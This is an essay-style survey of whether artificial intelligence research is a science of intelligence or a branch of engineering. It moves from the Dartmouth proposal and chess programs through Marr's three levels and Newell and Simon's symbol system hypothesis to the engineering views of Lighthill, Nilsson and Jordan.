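# Artificial Intelligence as a Science of Intelligence and as Engineering

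## The two aims of AI research, scientific and engineering

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to make machines do things people would call intelligent if a person did them, such as playing chess, translating a sentence or proving a theorem. Its engineering aim is to build systems that do a task well enough to be useful, even if no one can say why they work. It also has the scientific aim of explaining how intelligent behaviour comes about, whether or not the explanation has a practical use. Many people have pursued both aims, often in the same project. Researchers disagree about whether building a successful system also helps to explain intelligence, and some think the field has neglected the scientific aim.

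### The Dartmouth proposal

The field took its name from a funding proposal. In August 1955, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month study by ten people the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) based the study on the conjecture that people could describe learning, and everything else that makes up intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

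That conjecture contains both aims. Describing a feature of intelligence precisely is scientific work, and getting a machine to reproduce it is engineering. Because the machine depends on the description, the four did not need to say which aim they cared about more. They also did not say how much a machine must share with a person to "simulate" one. *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, a 1958 report for the Social Science Research Council, defines simulation modestly, as a computer taking the same inputs as a human subject in the laboratory and producing approximately the same outputs. A machine could meet that standard while working very differently from a mind.

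Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the proposal as a plan for science, in which researchers model intelligent behaviour on a computer and check the model against living creatures. The proposal supports this reading only in part. A mailing list that McCarthy ran after the meeting has a definition of the "artificial intelligence problem" as getting a machine to act in ways that would count as intelligent in a person, and an engineer with no interest in how people think could accept that aim. Rochester, in the research plan that McCarthy and colleagues attached to the proposal, saw two reasonable ways to build a machine with some originality. Researchers could find out how the brain produces originality and copy it, or they could pick a class of real problems and write a program that solves them. He thought either would probably succeed in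 the end, had spent most of his effort on the brain, and planned to try writing a program next.

At a symposium in March 1955, Anthony Oettinger, a pioneer of machine translation, had already distinguished more sharply between people who simulate the brain to build efficient machines that help with mental work and those who do it to understand the brain and behaviour. Cordeschi (2007), in *AI Turns Fifty*, thinks this was probably the first clear statement of the distinction. Oettinger added that engineers had usually done best by ignoring nature's methods, as with aircraft, which do not fly as birds do even though birds made people want to fly.

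The summer meeting settled none of this. McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that most people came for short periods and did no real joint work.

### Two chess programs

The scientific and engineering aims of AI can diverge widely, as chess shows. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), early researchers such as Alan Turing and Claude Shannon worked at a time when people expected better chess programs to reveal how human thought works. If that were right, improving a chess program would serve both aims.

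Almost all classical chess programs work in the same basic way. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, each with about 30 replies, and a game lasts about 80 half-moves (one move by one player). The number of positions to examine if the program followed every line to the end would have well over a hundred digits. So the program looks a few half-moves ahead, scores each position it reaches on things like material and mobility, and works backwards, assuming each side will choose what is best for itself.

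Someone who wants a chess program to win will make its search as fast and as wide as possible. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second.

To explain how a chess player chooses a move, researchers have to start by studying the player. In *An Example of Human Chess Play*, Newell and Simon (1964) used a recording of a man thinking aloud about one position to try to identify the steps in his reasoning, as groundwork for a program that would follow the same steps. They drew on earlier work by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose subjects seemed to consider no more than a hundred positions in up to fifteen minutes of analysis. Players forget to mention some positions, but Newell and Simon thought the true figure could not be more than double.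 Players also return repeatedly to the same line, looking a little further each time, and often judge a position by a single advantage. Newell and Simon concluded that any program that searches thousands of positions almost certainly works differently from a person.

The scientific and engineering aims need different tests of success. An engineer can judge a chess program by whether it wins, but a psychologist needs one that picks the same moves as a human player, blunders included, and for the same reasons. A program that beats everybody is therefore a poor model of a club player. Researchers still keep these tests separate. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a survey of chess research, puts playing strength and move quality in separate categories from human-likeness and the correctness of explanations.

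Failure also means something different for each aim. When a tournament program loses, its programmers look for the weakness, and any patch that stops the losses will do. When a model of a person fails, the theory behind it may be wrong. Rochester described such a case at the 1955 symposium. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that nerve cells that are active together strengthen their connections and so form groups, which he called cell assemblies. Rochester's team simulated this on an IBM computer, and no assemblies formed. One of Hebb's students revised the theory, and the team tried again with 63 simulated neurons, each connected to about eight others. Cordeschi reports that the results were better. Rochester held that a working simulation would support Hebb without proving that living brains work the same way, and that a failing one might force a change in the theory. The fault may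 instead lie in details that the programmer had to fill in because the verbal theory left them open. Fifty years later, in a remark that Correa da Silva quotes, Minsky complained that AI researchers published only their successes and could not have a science until they published their failures too.

The two aims also differ in what they allow researchers to leave out. An engineer may leave out anything that does not help to win. *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) lists human habits that chess programmers had dropped or never managed to reproduce. People discard most moves without examining them. Programmers gave this up around 1969 because their programs sometimes discarded good moves and faster computers let them check every move, though McCarthy later learned that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search. People also divide the board into regions and think about each separately.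 McCarthy argued that people would therefore play almost as well on a board 8 squares by 32, while programs of the kind then in use could not search deeply at all. He compared computer chess to a genetics in which researchers had spent the century breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science and very fast flies.

McCarthy's earlier lecture, *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), illustrates the loss with a chess endgame in which White must walk the king around a wall of pawns and capture one from behind. He asked entrants in the computer chess championship to try it, and their programs solved it in three to twenty seconds by brute search. A human player sees that Black's king must stay within eight particular squares to stop another pawn from promoting. Its exact moves therefore do not matter, and the player plans the whole walk as one step. If the white king started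 further away, the win would take 14 moves instead of 10, but a person would find it no harder.

McCarthy's claim that the field would have learned much by keeping human methods in chess programs is a guess, because the field took another path. Researchers also learned something from the programs built to win, which showed that champion-level chess does not require human planning. Few people could have been sure of that beforehand.

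### Explanation, prediction and mechanism

To predict a system's behaviour is to say in advance what it will do. To explain the behaviour is to identify what produces it, which also makes it possible to work out what would happen if the causes were different. A system's mechanism is its parts and the steps by which they produce its behaviour. Someone who has memorised a chess player's past games can predict the next opening without being able to explain it, but will predict badly if a new coach has since changed how the player opens. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) held in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that a theory should predict how a person performs on a task and also identify the processes at work and the mechanisms that carry them out.

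A hypothesis is testable if some possible observation would count against it. For example, de Groot's data went against the hypothesis that strong chess players choose better moves because they examine more positions. The number of positions examined did not distinguish his strong players from his weak ones, but a memory test did. Players saw a position for three to seven seconds and then rebuilt it. The grandmaster rebuilt positions perfectly and weaker players did worse, which led de Groot to suspect that perception mattered more than he had assumed.

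Three more terms belong mainly to present-day AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A trained network is a system of many adjustable numbers that an automatic procedure sets from data, whereas older programs followed rules written by hand. A language model is a trained network that learned by predicting text. Trained networks sharpen the difference between the two aims. Deep Blue's engineers knew what their program was adding up, but the builders of a trained network can reach an excellent benchmark score without knowing how the network achieves it.

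Researchers can still test hypotheses about a trained network. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) does this with a board game. It starts from van Opheusden and colleagues' model of how people choose moves, in which the player looks ahead along a tree of possible continuations, passes the scores back to the first move and picks the best. Nobody can see the tree in a person's head, but language models write out their reasoning, so the researchers recovered the trees from the text. They then tried to predict the language models' moves using the whole tree, a short-sighted reading of it, or no tree at all. If the version with no tree had predicted just as well, the written search would have been irrelevant to the choice of move. The moves fit short-sighted planning.

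### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a British neuroscientist, devised the best-known scheme for saying what a full explanation contains. He had worked out a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, but realised that even if it was correct, it would not tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm. Finding a brain cell that responds to hands had not helped anyone build a hand-detector either. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) concluded that the sciences of brain cells and of perception described behaviour without explaining it. So he moved to the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, because he believed that the way to find out what is difficult about a task is to try to do it.

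His example is the cash register in a supermarket, and he asks three questions about it.

The question at the top level is what the machine computes, and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods and splitting them into two piles make no difference, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr calls it a theorem that these conditions define addition. That is a little too strong, since taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes also satisfies all four, and would charge about 1.26 for two items at 1 each. But he is right that the "why" consists of requirements imposed by the task, which narrow down what the machine could sensibly compute. These requirements apply to any cash register, whatever is inside it.

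The next question is what procedure the machine follows. A cash register represents prices as decimal digits, adds the rightmost column first and carries when the sum passes 9. It could instead work in binary, where thirty-seven is 100101, and get the same total. The last question is what physical material carries out the procedure. Either gears or chips can store the digits and do the carrying, and a child adding with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register. Marr mentions a machine made of wooden Tinkertoy pieces that plays noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose.

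The levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing the answer at one does not give the answer at the next. There need not be exactly three levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) presents an earlier version with four, the extra one being for committing a procedure to particular mechanisms.

In these terms, Deep Blue and Kasparov did roughly the same thing at the top level, which was to turn a position into a good move, but they used different procedures in different materials. A match result compares them only at the top level. To tell procedures apart, Marr recommends looking at how they break, because different procedures fail in different ways when they run short of information or time. He and Tomaso Poggio had done this when studying how the brain combines the views from two eyes. Experiments on human vision showed that their first procedure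 was not the brain's and that a later one was roughly right, while their top-level theory stayed the same. A person's mistakes are therefore some of the best evidence a scientist can have, though an engineer would want to remove them.

### How the scientific aim differs from psychology and neuroscience

Psychologists study what people do, and neuroscientists study brains. AI researchers with a scientific aim ask how intelligent behaviour is possible, and try to answer by building something that behaves intelligently. According to the textbook section *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, the advantage of this approach is that researchers can inspect a program that embodies a theory, alter it and run it again, which they cannot do as freely with a person.

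The same textbook compares AI to aerodynamics. Someone who studied flight by dissecting birds and bats could conclude that flying requires flapping. The search for principles that apply to anything that flies produced both aeroplanes and the science of aerodynamics. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI, because everyone could agree on whether a machine had left the ground, whereas intelligence has no generally accepted definition, as Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020) point out in *A clarification of misconceptions, myths and desired status of artificial intelligence*.

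They also deny that AI aims to explain how the brain works, which is true of most of the field but not all of it. Newell and Simon did want to explain human thought, though not at the level of nerve cells. So the scientific aim has a narrower form, which is to explain human intelligence, and a wider form, which is to explain intelligence in any system. Whether a program makes the same mistakes as people is central evidence for the narrower form but matters little for the wider one.

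### Five positions

Researchers who have thought about the two aims have arrived at five main positions.

- Newell and Simon (1976) held that building a program and watching it run is itself an experiment about intelligence, so the two aims advance together.
- Others hold that AI is engineering, and that a system which does its job well owes nobody a theory of the mind.
- The computer scientist Hector Levesque argues that the scientific aim is the important one and that the field has neglected it, rewarding systems that succeed by shortcuts, meaning ways of getting the right answers without the ability the test was meant to detect.
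- Some cognitive scientists want AI to supply theories of human cognition, and think it a mistake to treat the systems themselves as replicas of a mind.
- The newest position is that trained networks are themselves the thing to study, as a biologist studies an organism that nobody designed.

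## The view that building programs is itself the experiment

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had spent twenty years writing programs that solve problems when they received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, in October 1975. Their prize lecture, published the following March as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, treated every new program as an experiment. Its builder asks a question about nature, and the program's behaviour gives clues to the answer. If Newell and Simon were right, the scientific and engineering aims of AI hardly compete, since building a system is already a way of finding out how intelligence is possible.

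Newell and Simon granted that this is an unusual kind of experiment, and compared it with the methods of astronomy and geology. But people design programs, so they can look inside a program and connect what it did with how its parts fit together. A fertiliser trial, by contrast, needs many plots, because plants vary and it is hard to see why one seedling did better than another. Their example was a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. Possible lines of proof multiply at every step, and a new prover may not limit them in the way its author hoped. Nobody needs to run a hundred copies to establish this statistically. After a few runs and a look inside, the author can find the flaw and start on the next version.

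Newell and Simon accepted that people also build programs to get a job done, and objected only to the public's belief that this was the sole reason. In their account, one program can be both a tool and an experiment, and what researchers learn from the experiments later helps them make better tools. That learning depends on somebody examining how the program worked after it has run, which a company with a working scheduling program may have little reason to do.

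### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon expected such experiments to lead to what they called laws of qualitative structure, which are short, general statements about the kind of thing a science studies, rather than to equations. One example is the cell doctrine in biology, which holds that all living organisms consist of cells. Biologists who accepted it still had to find out what cells contain, but they knew where to look. Another example is plate tectonics, which holds that the earth's surface consists of huge, slowly moving plates. Geologists accepted this only after it had explained many details that fit together, such as the matching plants, animals and rock layers of West Africa and north-eastern South America.

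Newell and Simon's own law concerns physical symbol systems. A symbol is a physical pattern, such as a mark on paper or a set of charges in a chip, and symbols combine into larger structures called expressions. The system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates a thing if, given the expression, the system can affect the thing or behave in ways that depend on it. In a program that manages a bakery's stock, the entry "flour" designates the flour if the program orders more as the flour runs down. An expression can also designate a process, and the system interprets the expression by carrying out the process. The bakery's program does this when it reaches the instruction "reorder flour" and sends the order. Newell and Simon's other conditions include that a symbol can stand for any expression, that expressions last until something changes them,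 and that the system can hold a practically unlimited number of them. An ordinary general-purpose computer very nearly fits this description.

The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". General intelligent action here means behaviour with the same scope as human behaviour, which suits the system's ends and surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. Sufficiency means that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. Necessity means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.

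A single person, animal or machine with general intelligence would refute the necessity half of the hypothesis if its workings turned out to involve no such symbols. This makes the hypothesis stricter than some of the laws that Newell and Simon compared it with. As they pointed out, the germ theory of disease is valuable even though germs don't cause many diseases, because it tells doctors what kind of cause to look for.

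The sufficiency half is much harder to refute. If a program fails, its author can always reply that a larger or differently organised one would succeed. A proof that no symbol system can produce some part of intelligence would refute the claim. Without one, repeated failures at one kind of task could at most make the claim hard to believe.

In 1975 the evidence that symbol manipulation was sufficient for intelligence came from what AI programs could do. The first chess programs struggled to play legal moves, but within ten or fifteen years their successors could compete with serious amateurs. A few programs worked at expert level, including Arthur Samuel's draughts program and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from chemical data. Programs that had to see, hear or move about were far below human level. Newell and Simon's evidence that symbol manipulation was necessary came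 from psychology, where symbol-manipulating programs had become the leading models of human problem solving.

They also argued that the hypothesis had no serious rival. Neither behaviourists nor Gestalt psychologists had shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and both groups' theories were vague enough to be restated in terms of symbols.

This is the weakest part of their case, because a twenty-year-old field might not have thought of the rival yet.

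### Means-ends analysis and people thinking aloud

Even if all intelligent systems manipulate symbols, that does not explain how they solve problems. Newell and Simon's answer was heuristic search. The system generates a candidate solution and keeps changing it until it passes a test, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose the changes. They illustrated this with equations of the form AX + B = CX + D. With numbers, one such equation is:

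7X + 4 = 3X + 20

A solution has the form "X = some number", where the number makes the two sides of the equation equal. A crude program could try whole numbers in order from 0 and would reach the right answer, 4, on its fifth attempt. If the answer were 4.5, it would run forever. Means-ends analysis compares the current expression with the form of the answer, picks out a difference, and applies a step that reduces it without changing the solution.

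1. The right-hand side has an unwanted 3X. Subtracting 3X from both sides gives 4X + 4 = 20.
2. The left-hand side has an unwanted 4. Subtracting 4 from both sides gives 4X = 16.
3. The X has an unwanted coefficient of 4. Dividing both sides by 4 gives X = 4.

This takes three steps for any numbers, as long as the two coefficients of X differ. A solver with ten permissible moves at each step and no way to choose among them would face a thousand three-step sequences. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of searching a system does is not a measure of its intelligence. An intelligent system uses information in the problem to avoid most of the search.

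Newell and Simon built means-ends analysis into the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program from about 1957, and took many of its mechanisms from transcripts of people thinking aloud, a method they also used for chess. In *GPS*, Newell and Simon (1961) followed an engineering student who had to turn one string of logical symbols into another using twelve permitted rules. At one point the student could almost apply a rule that would combine the two halves of the expression, but one letter lacked a negation sign, so the student looked for another rule to change that letter. Similarly, when a promising step does not fit the current expression, GPS treats the mismatch as a new difference to reduce.

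Newell and Simon compared the steps that GPS printed out with the student's transcript and found much in common, but also some differences. The student applied one rule to both halves of the expression, then decided it should have applied only to the left half and went back to correct the step. GPS had no mechanism for making such a correction. Researchers use mismatches like this to revise the program, then compare it with people again before moving on to other kinds of problem. They exclude any process that people cannot manage, such as very fast arithmetic.

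Newell and colleagues had already said in 1958 that such a program should predict which problems in a series a person with that program would solve, and how long each problem would take relative to the others. Times and success rates are firmer evidence than a transcript, because people do not say everything they think, and the researchers who wrote the program also decide what counts as a match with the transcript.

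### Why a made thing needs experiments

In lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1968, Simon argued that programs can be studied scientifically even though people made them and could have made them differently. In the resulting book, *The Sciences of the Artificial*, now in its third edition, Simon (1996) pointed out that designers never get exactly what they want. As long as an artefact copes easily, its behaviour reflects only its purpose and its surroundings. A bridge in normal use is just a level surface for traffic, and people learn about its materials when somebody overloads it. Similarly, people learn most about a program's internal workings when a task is too hard for it, which is close to Marr's advice to look at how a procedure breaks.

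Simon also asked how anyone could learn something new from a simulation, given that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. He replied that people can know all the assumptions and still not know what follows from them. Meteorologists, for example, know the equations for a small region of air but need a computer to work out the weather they predict.

The same goes for computers themselves. Engineers who designed the first time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once, had only fragments of theory to guide them. Most of the systems had serious faults at first, and most predictions of their performance were badly wrong. The engineers built the systems, watched how they ran and changed them to improve them. Simon thought scientists could study computers as they would study rabbits or chipmunks, by observing how they behave in different conditions.

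In an invited talk at the main American AI conference, Simon (1993) complained that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* had drifted from articles that describe and evaluate particular programs towards articles that prove theorems about intelligence. He thought that nearly everything people knew about machine intelligence came from building programs and examining their performance, and that theory came afterwards, when researchers noticed which components many successful programs shared. He expected a mature science of AI to look more like molecular biology or geophysics than like mathematics, with no equivalent of Newton's laws of motion. A 2026 proposal for a "learning mechanics" of trained networks would prove him wrong on that last point if it succeeded.

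Simon (1995) made the argument in a 33-page paper subtitled "An Empirical Science", published in *Artificial Intelligence*, the journal he had criticised. He objected to starting with mathematics, though not to mathematics itself, and he acknowledged that some of the existing theory was formal. A theorem about an idealised problem solver holds for every system that meets its assumptions, but someone still has to check whether any real program meets them.

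### What a working program leaves open

Suppose a program built on means-ends analysis solves every equation it receives. It contains a set of legal moves, a list of differences to look for, and a table that matches each difference with a move that reduces it. The program may succeed because of the method, or because the programmer did all the hard thinking while writing the table. No number of successful runs will show which explanation is correct.

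Simon had a reply to this. *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, his 1992 article for psychologists, describes a program as a theory in the same sense as Newton's equations, because it determines the system's next state from its present state and outside input. Researchers can alter one component of the program and see how its performance changes. If they scrambled the table in the equation solver and the solver began to wander, they would know the table mattered. This is a good reply, but it changes the experiment, because the evidence now comes from comparing two versions of a program, which is more than Newell and Simon had asked for in 1975. They were right that running a program once and looking inside will often reveal why it failed, but finding out why it succeeded usually takes a comparison.

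A working program also shows only one way of doing a task, and there may be others. Simon discussed a dispute about how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Some psychologists held that people plan the moves in their heads, and others that people react to the arrangement in front of them. "A running program is the moment of truth", Simon wrote, and researchers had by then written programs of both kinds that solved the puzzle. These programs showed that a symbol system can work either way, but Simon said that only extensive study of people could settle which way they work.

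One way to narrow the choice is to measure the parts of a theory separately. Simon's example concerns short-term memory, which holds material for only about two seconds unless the person rehearses it. Other experiments had shown that it takes about 300 milliseconds to bring a familiar word back from long-term memory, and about 80 milliseconds to pronounce each syllable. If people can hold only what they can rehearse in the time available, then

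2,000 = 300C + 80S

where C is the number of words (or other familiar units) and S the number of syllables. The equation predicts that people can hold about five words of one syllable but fewer than four words of three syllables. Because the numbers come from earlier experiments, a researcher cannot adjust them to make the prediction fit. A program that used them would be easier to believe than one whose author had chosen the numbers to match the data.

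Newell and Simon also drew a conclusion from experiments with chess programs that later events overturned. Programs that searched large trees of moves had produced modest results, and the two judged brute-force search a much less promising route to good chess than it had once seemed. They called this "one of the important empirical findings" of chess research, though they added that no theory ruled out a strong brute-force program. Twenty-two years after their lecture, Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by brute force. The experiments had shown what brute force could do on the computers of the early 1970s, but the conclusion about its promise was a forecast.

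### Names that promise too much

Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, published a more embarrassing criticism in April 1976, a month after the Turing lecture appeared in print. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) described a habit he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who wants a program to understand English names its main routine UNDERSTAND, and then readers, and especially the programmer, assume that it understands something. McDermott suggested naming the routine G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still argue that it understood anything. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" (GPS) had caused needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been better. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *GPS* also describes this excitement, recalling the hope that a single program could solve any problem, given a suitable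 description.

This matters if programs are experiments. If a routine called UNDERSTAND only matches keywords, a successful run is evidence about keyword matching, and recording it as evidence about understanding misreports the result. McDermott also mocked researchers who described a grand program and mentioned in passing that they had written only a preliminary version. Ireson-Paine, who recommended McDermott's paper to programmers 33 years later, explained that such researchers act as though finding the faults of version one were the same as having written version two, which discourages others from doing the work. By Newell and Simon's standard, nobody has run the second experiment, because version two has not been written.

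They had a partial answer to the complaint about names. They admitted that the word "symbol" anticipated the interpretation they wanted, but they defined designation by what a system does. If somebody renamed the bakery program's "flour" entry G0034, the orders would still go up as the flour ran down, so the symbol passes McDermott's test.

The word "understand" is harder to justify by this test. In his 1992 article Simon described ZBIE, a program that learned language from simple sentences paired with diagrams of what they described. He maintained that ZBIE genuinely understood its sentences, because their words denoted objects and relations in the diagrams. ZBIE meets the definition of designation, but a program that connects "dog" with a shape in a diagram has no information about barking or biting, and most people would expect anyone who understood the word to know that dogs bark and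 bite.

The habit has lasted longer than the programs McDermott had in mind. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms were common in work on language models and becoming more so. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that such terms still influence researchers' ideas of how general a system's abilities are. Programmers do not name the internal parts of a trained network, so researchers now give wishful names to what the whole system does, or to the benchmark it has passed.

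### What trained networks did to the hypothesis

Newell and Simon's programs manipulated symbols that people had chosen. Today's strongest AI systems are trained networks that converse, write software and do mathematics, a far wider range of tasks than any program of the 1970s could handle. Their success affects the two halves of the hypothesis differently.

Defenders of the sufficiency half can count the networks as a success, because the networks run on digital computers, which are very nearly physical symbol systems by definition. Newell and Simon had said that a large enough system could show general intelligence with the right organisation, which in this case came from training.

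The success of neural networks would support any claim that computers can be intelligent, but Newell and Simon wrote that their hypothesis went far beyond the familiar point that a universal machine can carry out any computation people can specify. It was a claim about architecture. The symbols in the computer that runs a network designate the network's numbers, and no programmer supplied symbols for dogs, kings or flour. The networks' success therefore supports the sufficiency half of the hypothesis if that half means only that computers are enough for intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that symbols for the things a system reasons about are what make it intelligent.

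The necessity half could still hold, even though the same networks behave intelligently and their builders put in no such symbols. Newell and Simon's claim was about what analysis would find in a system, whether or not anyone had put it there, and a network might develop symbols of its own during training. Chen et al. (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn processes such as symbolic reasoning. Language models also write out their working as text, and many can write a computer program and run it. A written program is an expression that designates a process, and running it is interpretation in the 1976 sense. A language model together with its text and tools therefore comes close to being a physical symbol system, whatever goes on inside the network.

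Simon would probably have argued that networks and symbols describe the mind at different levels. In 1992 he placed networks of simple units at a lower level than symbols and compared the two levels to particle physics and genetics. Mendel worked out the rules of inheritance without knowing about chromosomes, and geneticists don't need to know about quarks. On this view, researchers will find symbols when they describe a trained network at a higher level.

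This defence may make the hypothesis impossible to refute, because almost any internal pattern that affects behaviour in step with something outside the system satisfies the condition of designation. If every such pattern counts as a symbol, the hypothesis would have the fault that Newell and Simon found in behaviourism and Gestalt psychology. The other conditions in their definition are firmer, and researchers could test whether a network's internal patterns keep their identity until something changes them, and whether the network can combine them freely into new expressions. If a generally intelligent network failed those tests, and reasoned without the help of written text, the necessity half of the hypothesis would be false. Chen et al. cite evidence that networks can learn symbolic processes, but nobody has shown that general intelligence is impossible without them, as the hypothesis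 requires.

Trained networks have also weakened Newell and Simon's opening argument, which was that a few runs would teach researchers a great deal because programs are not black boxes. A researcher can read every number in a trained network but will usually still not know why it gave a particular answer. Finding out requires experiments on the network's insides, like those a biologist would do on an animal, so Simon's comparison with rabbits and chipmunks now fits AI systems better than his example of the theorem prover does.

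## The view that AI is engineering

People who regard AI as engineering think the whole field can succeed by building systems that satisfy their users. Few people who rely on a machine translation know how the program produced it, but they can tell whether it reads well, and a company whose program satisfies them has achieved its aim. Those who hold the engineering view think theories of the mind have rarely helped anyone build a useful system, so AI loses nothing by leaving minds to psychologists and neuroscientists. Levesque's complaint that the field has turned into technology would not trouble them. Newell and Simon thought every new program was an experiment on intelligence, but people who see AI as engineering would welcome what they learn about intelligence from a program without making it their goal.

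### Lighthill's three categories

An early argument for splitting up AI came from outside the field. In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who studied fluid dynamics, for an independent opinion on AI research. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, Lighthill (1973) sorted the research into three categories by purpose. The British government later relied on his assessment when it ended support for AI at most universities.

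Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that take over particular jobs from people, such as reading print or assembling products. Category C was the computer-based study of the central nervous system, where researchers model processes such as vision and memory, then compare the models with experimental data. Category B was the "bridge" between them and consisted mainly of building robots. Lighthill used "robot" for any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing useful work, so a chess program counted as one.

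Lighthill respected both A and C, although each had achieved less than people had hoped, but he thought they had little to do with each other. Someone automating a factory needs to talk to control engineers, while someone modelling the cerebellum needs to talk to neurobiologists. Both may speak of "pattern recognition" and "learning", but getting a machine to recognise patterns for a practical purpose need not resemble finding out how a brain does it. He therefore thought AI was a single field only if category B gave the other two useful ideas, and he concluded that it did not. Robots used large amounts of computer time to tell a few everyday objects apart. General problem-solving programs interested psychologists but did badly on real problems, and the best chess programs played at the level of an English county club player.

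Lighthill blamed much of the trouble on the combinatorial explosion. A program that reasons from a store of facts has to consider ways of combining them, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. Ten facts make 120 possible groups of three, while a thousand make more than 166 million. Programs worked only when programmers supplied detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. He predicted that over the next 25 years automation would join the industries that used it, the study of the nervous system would join psychology and neurobiology, and AI would no longer be seen as a single field.

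Some of his judgements about engineering now look mistaken. He described machine reading of handwriting as completely out of reach and the money spent on recognising ordinary speech as wholly wasted, but trained networks now do both well. His case for dividing the field depends on whether anything worth studying lies between automation and the study of the brain, not on these judgements.

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, replied that Lighthill had left out AI's main scientific activity, the study of the structure of information and of problem solving, independent of any application and of how people or animals solve problems. He argued that people, animals and robots all face a world in which objects move about, actions have only partly predictable effects, and nobody has all the relevant information. He inferred that the way to solve a problem depends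 more on the kind of problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player has neurons or transistors.

He gave an example from chess. Lighthill had written that a chess program's skill lies in its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position, and the first chess programmers had assumed the same. Experiments showed that choosing which lines of play to examine matters more, because programs usually make mistakes by failing to examine the right line. This finding concerns chess as a problem rather than the brain, and nobody needed it for a product.

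McCarthy's answer shows that there is a third subject, but not that engineers need it. The failure of his own forecast about chess suggests that they may not. He expected that programs would have to recognise patterns and handle what he called chess ideas to play at master level, but they reached that level mainly by searching faster.

McCarthy also complained of what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease among his colleagues. A researcher gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes a paper about it without identifying the mechanism that made it possible. The field's newsletter, for instance, printed the scores of computer chess games as though the programs' workings could not be inspected. An engineer would hardly consider this a fault, since the paper reports that the program works.

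### A discipline of techniques

Nils Nilsson wrote in a 1971 textbook that AI was, or soon would be, an engineering discipline, because its main goal was to build things. In *Artificial Intelligence: Engineering, Science, or Slogan?*, Nilsson (1982) compared AI to applied mathematics. Applied mathematicians develop methods that other people use on bridges or epidemics. Similarly, he thought, AI researchers develop languages for writing down knowledge and techniques for drawing conclusions from it, and mostly need not care what the knowledge is about. He made an exception for common sense about the everyday world, because no other specialty covered it. He wanted to leave seeing and moving out of AI, since they seemed to rest on a different technology from reasoning.

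In *The Nature of AI*, Bundy (1983) placed AI between psychology and commercial software, much as applied mathematics stands between physics and mechanical engineering. He observed that most AI researchers explore techniques, rather than turning their programs into products or running the experiments that would show that a program works as a mind does. Bundy concluded that mainstream AI is not an empirical science, since it deals with abstract things as mathematicians deal with numbers. This directly contradicts Newell and Simon, although they would have welcomed his advice that researchers compare techniques openly and value negative results. He thought that even a dull program made of if-then rules could teach something by showing where such rules fail, but that its author would usually hide the failure for fear of losing a PhD.

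The comparison with mathematics suits the logical languages Nilsson had in mind better than it suits trained networks. A logician can prove what follows from a set of statements, but nobody can yet prove in advance what a large network will learn from its data. Its builders have to train it to find out, which is an empirical procedure. Trained networks also handle both seeing and reasoning, which Nilsson expected to need separate technologies.

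Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted AI to be more like civil engineering. His essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, published online in 2018 and in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2019, begins with an ultrasound scan of his unborn child. Because of white spots near the heart, a geneticist put the risk of Down's syndrome at 1 in 20. The test that would settle the question had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan discovered that the 1 in 20 figure came from a British study done ten years earlier with a lower-resolution machine, and he suspected that the new machine was showing specks the old one would have missed. The geneticist remembered that diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. Jordan and his wife declined the test, and the baby was healthy.

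To prevent this near miss, the hospital needed a way to track where its numbers came from and whether they still held on new equipment. A machine that thought like a person would not have prevented it. Jordan compared the situation to building before civil engineering existed, when people put up bridges based on experience and some fell down. He added that civil engineers did not begin by trying to create an artificial bricklayer.

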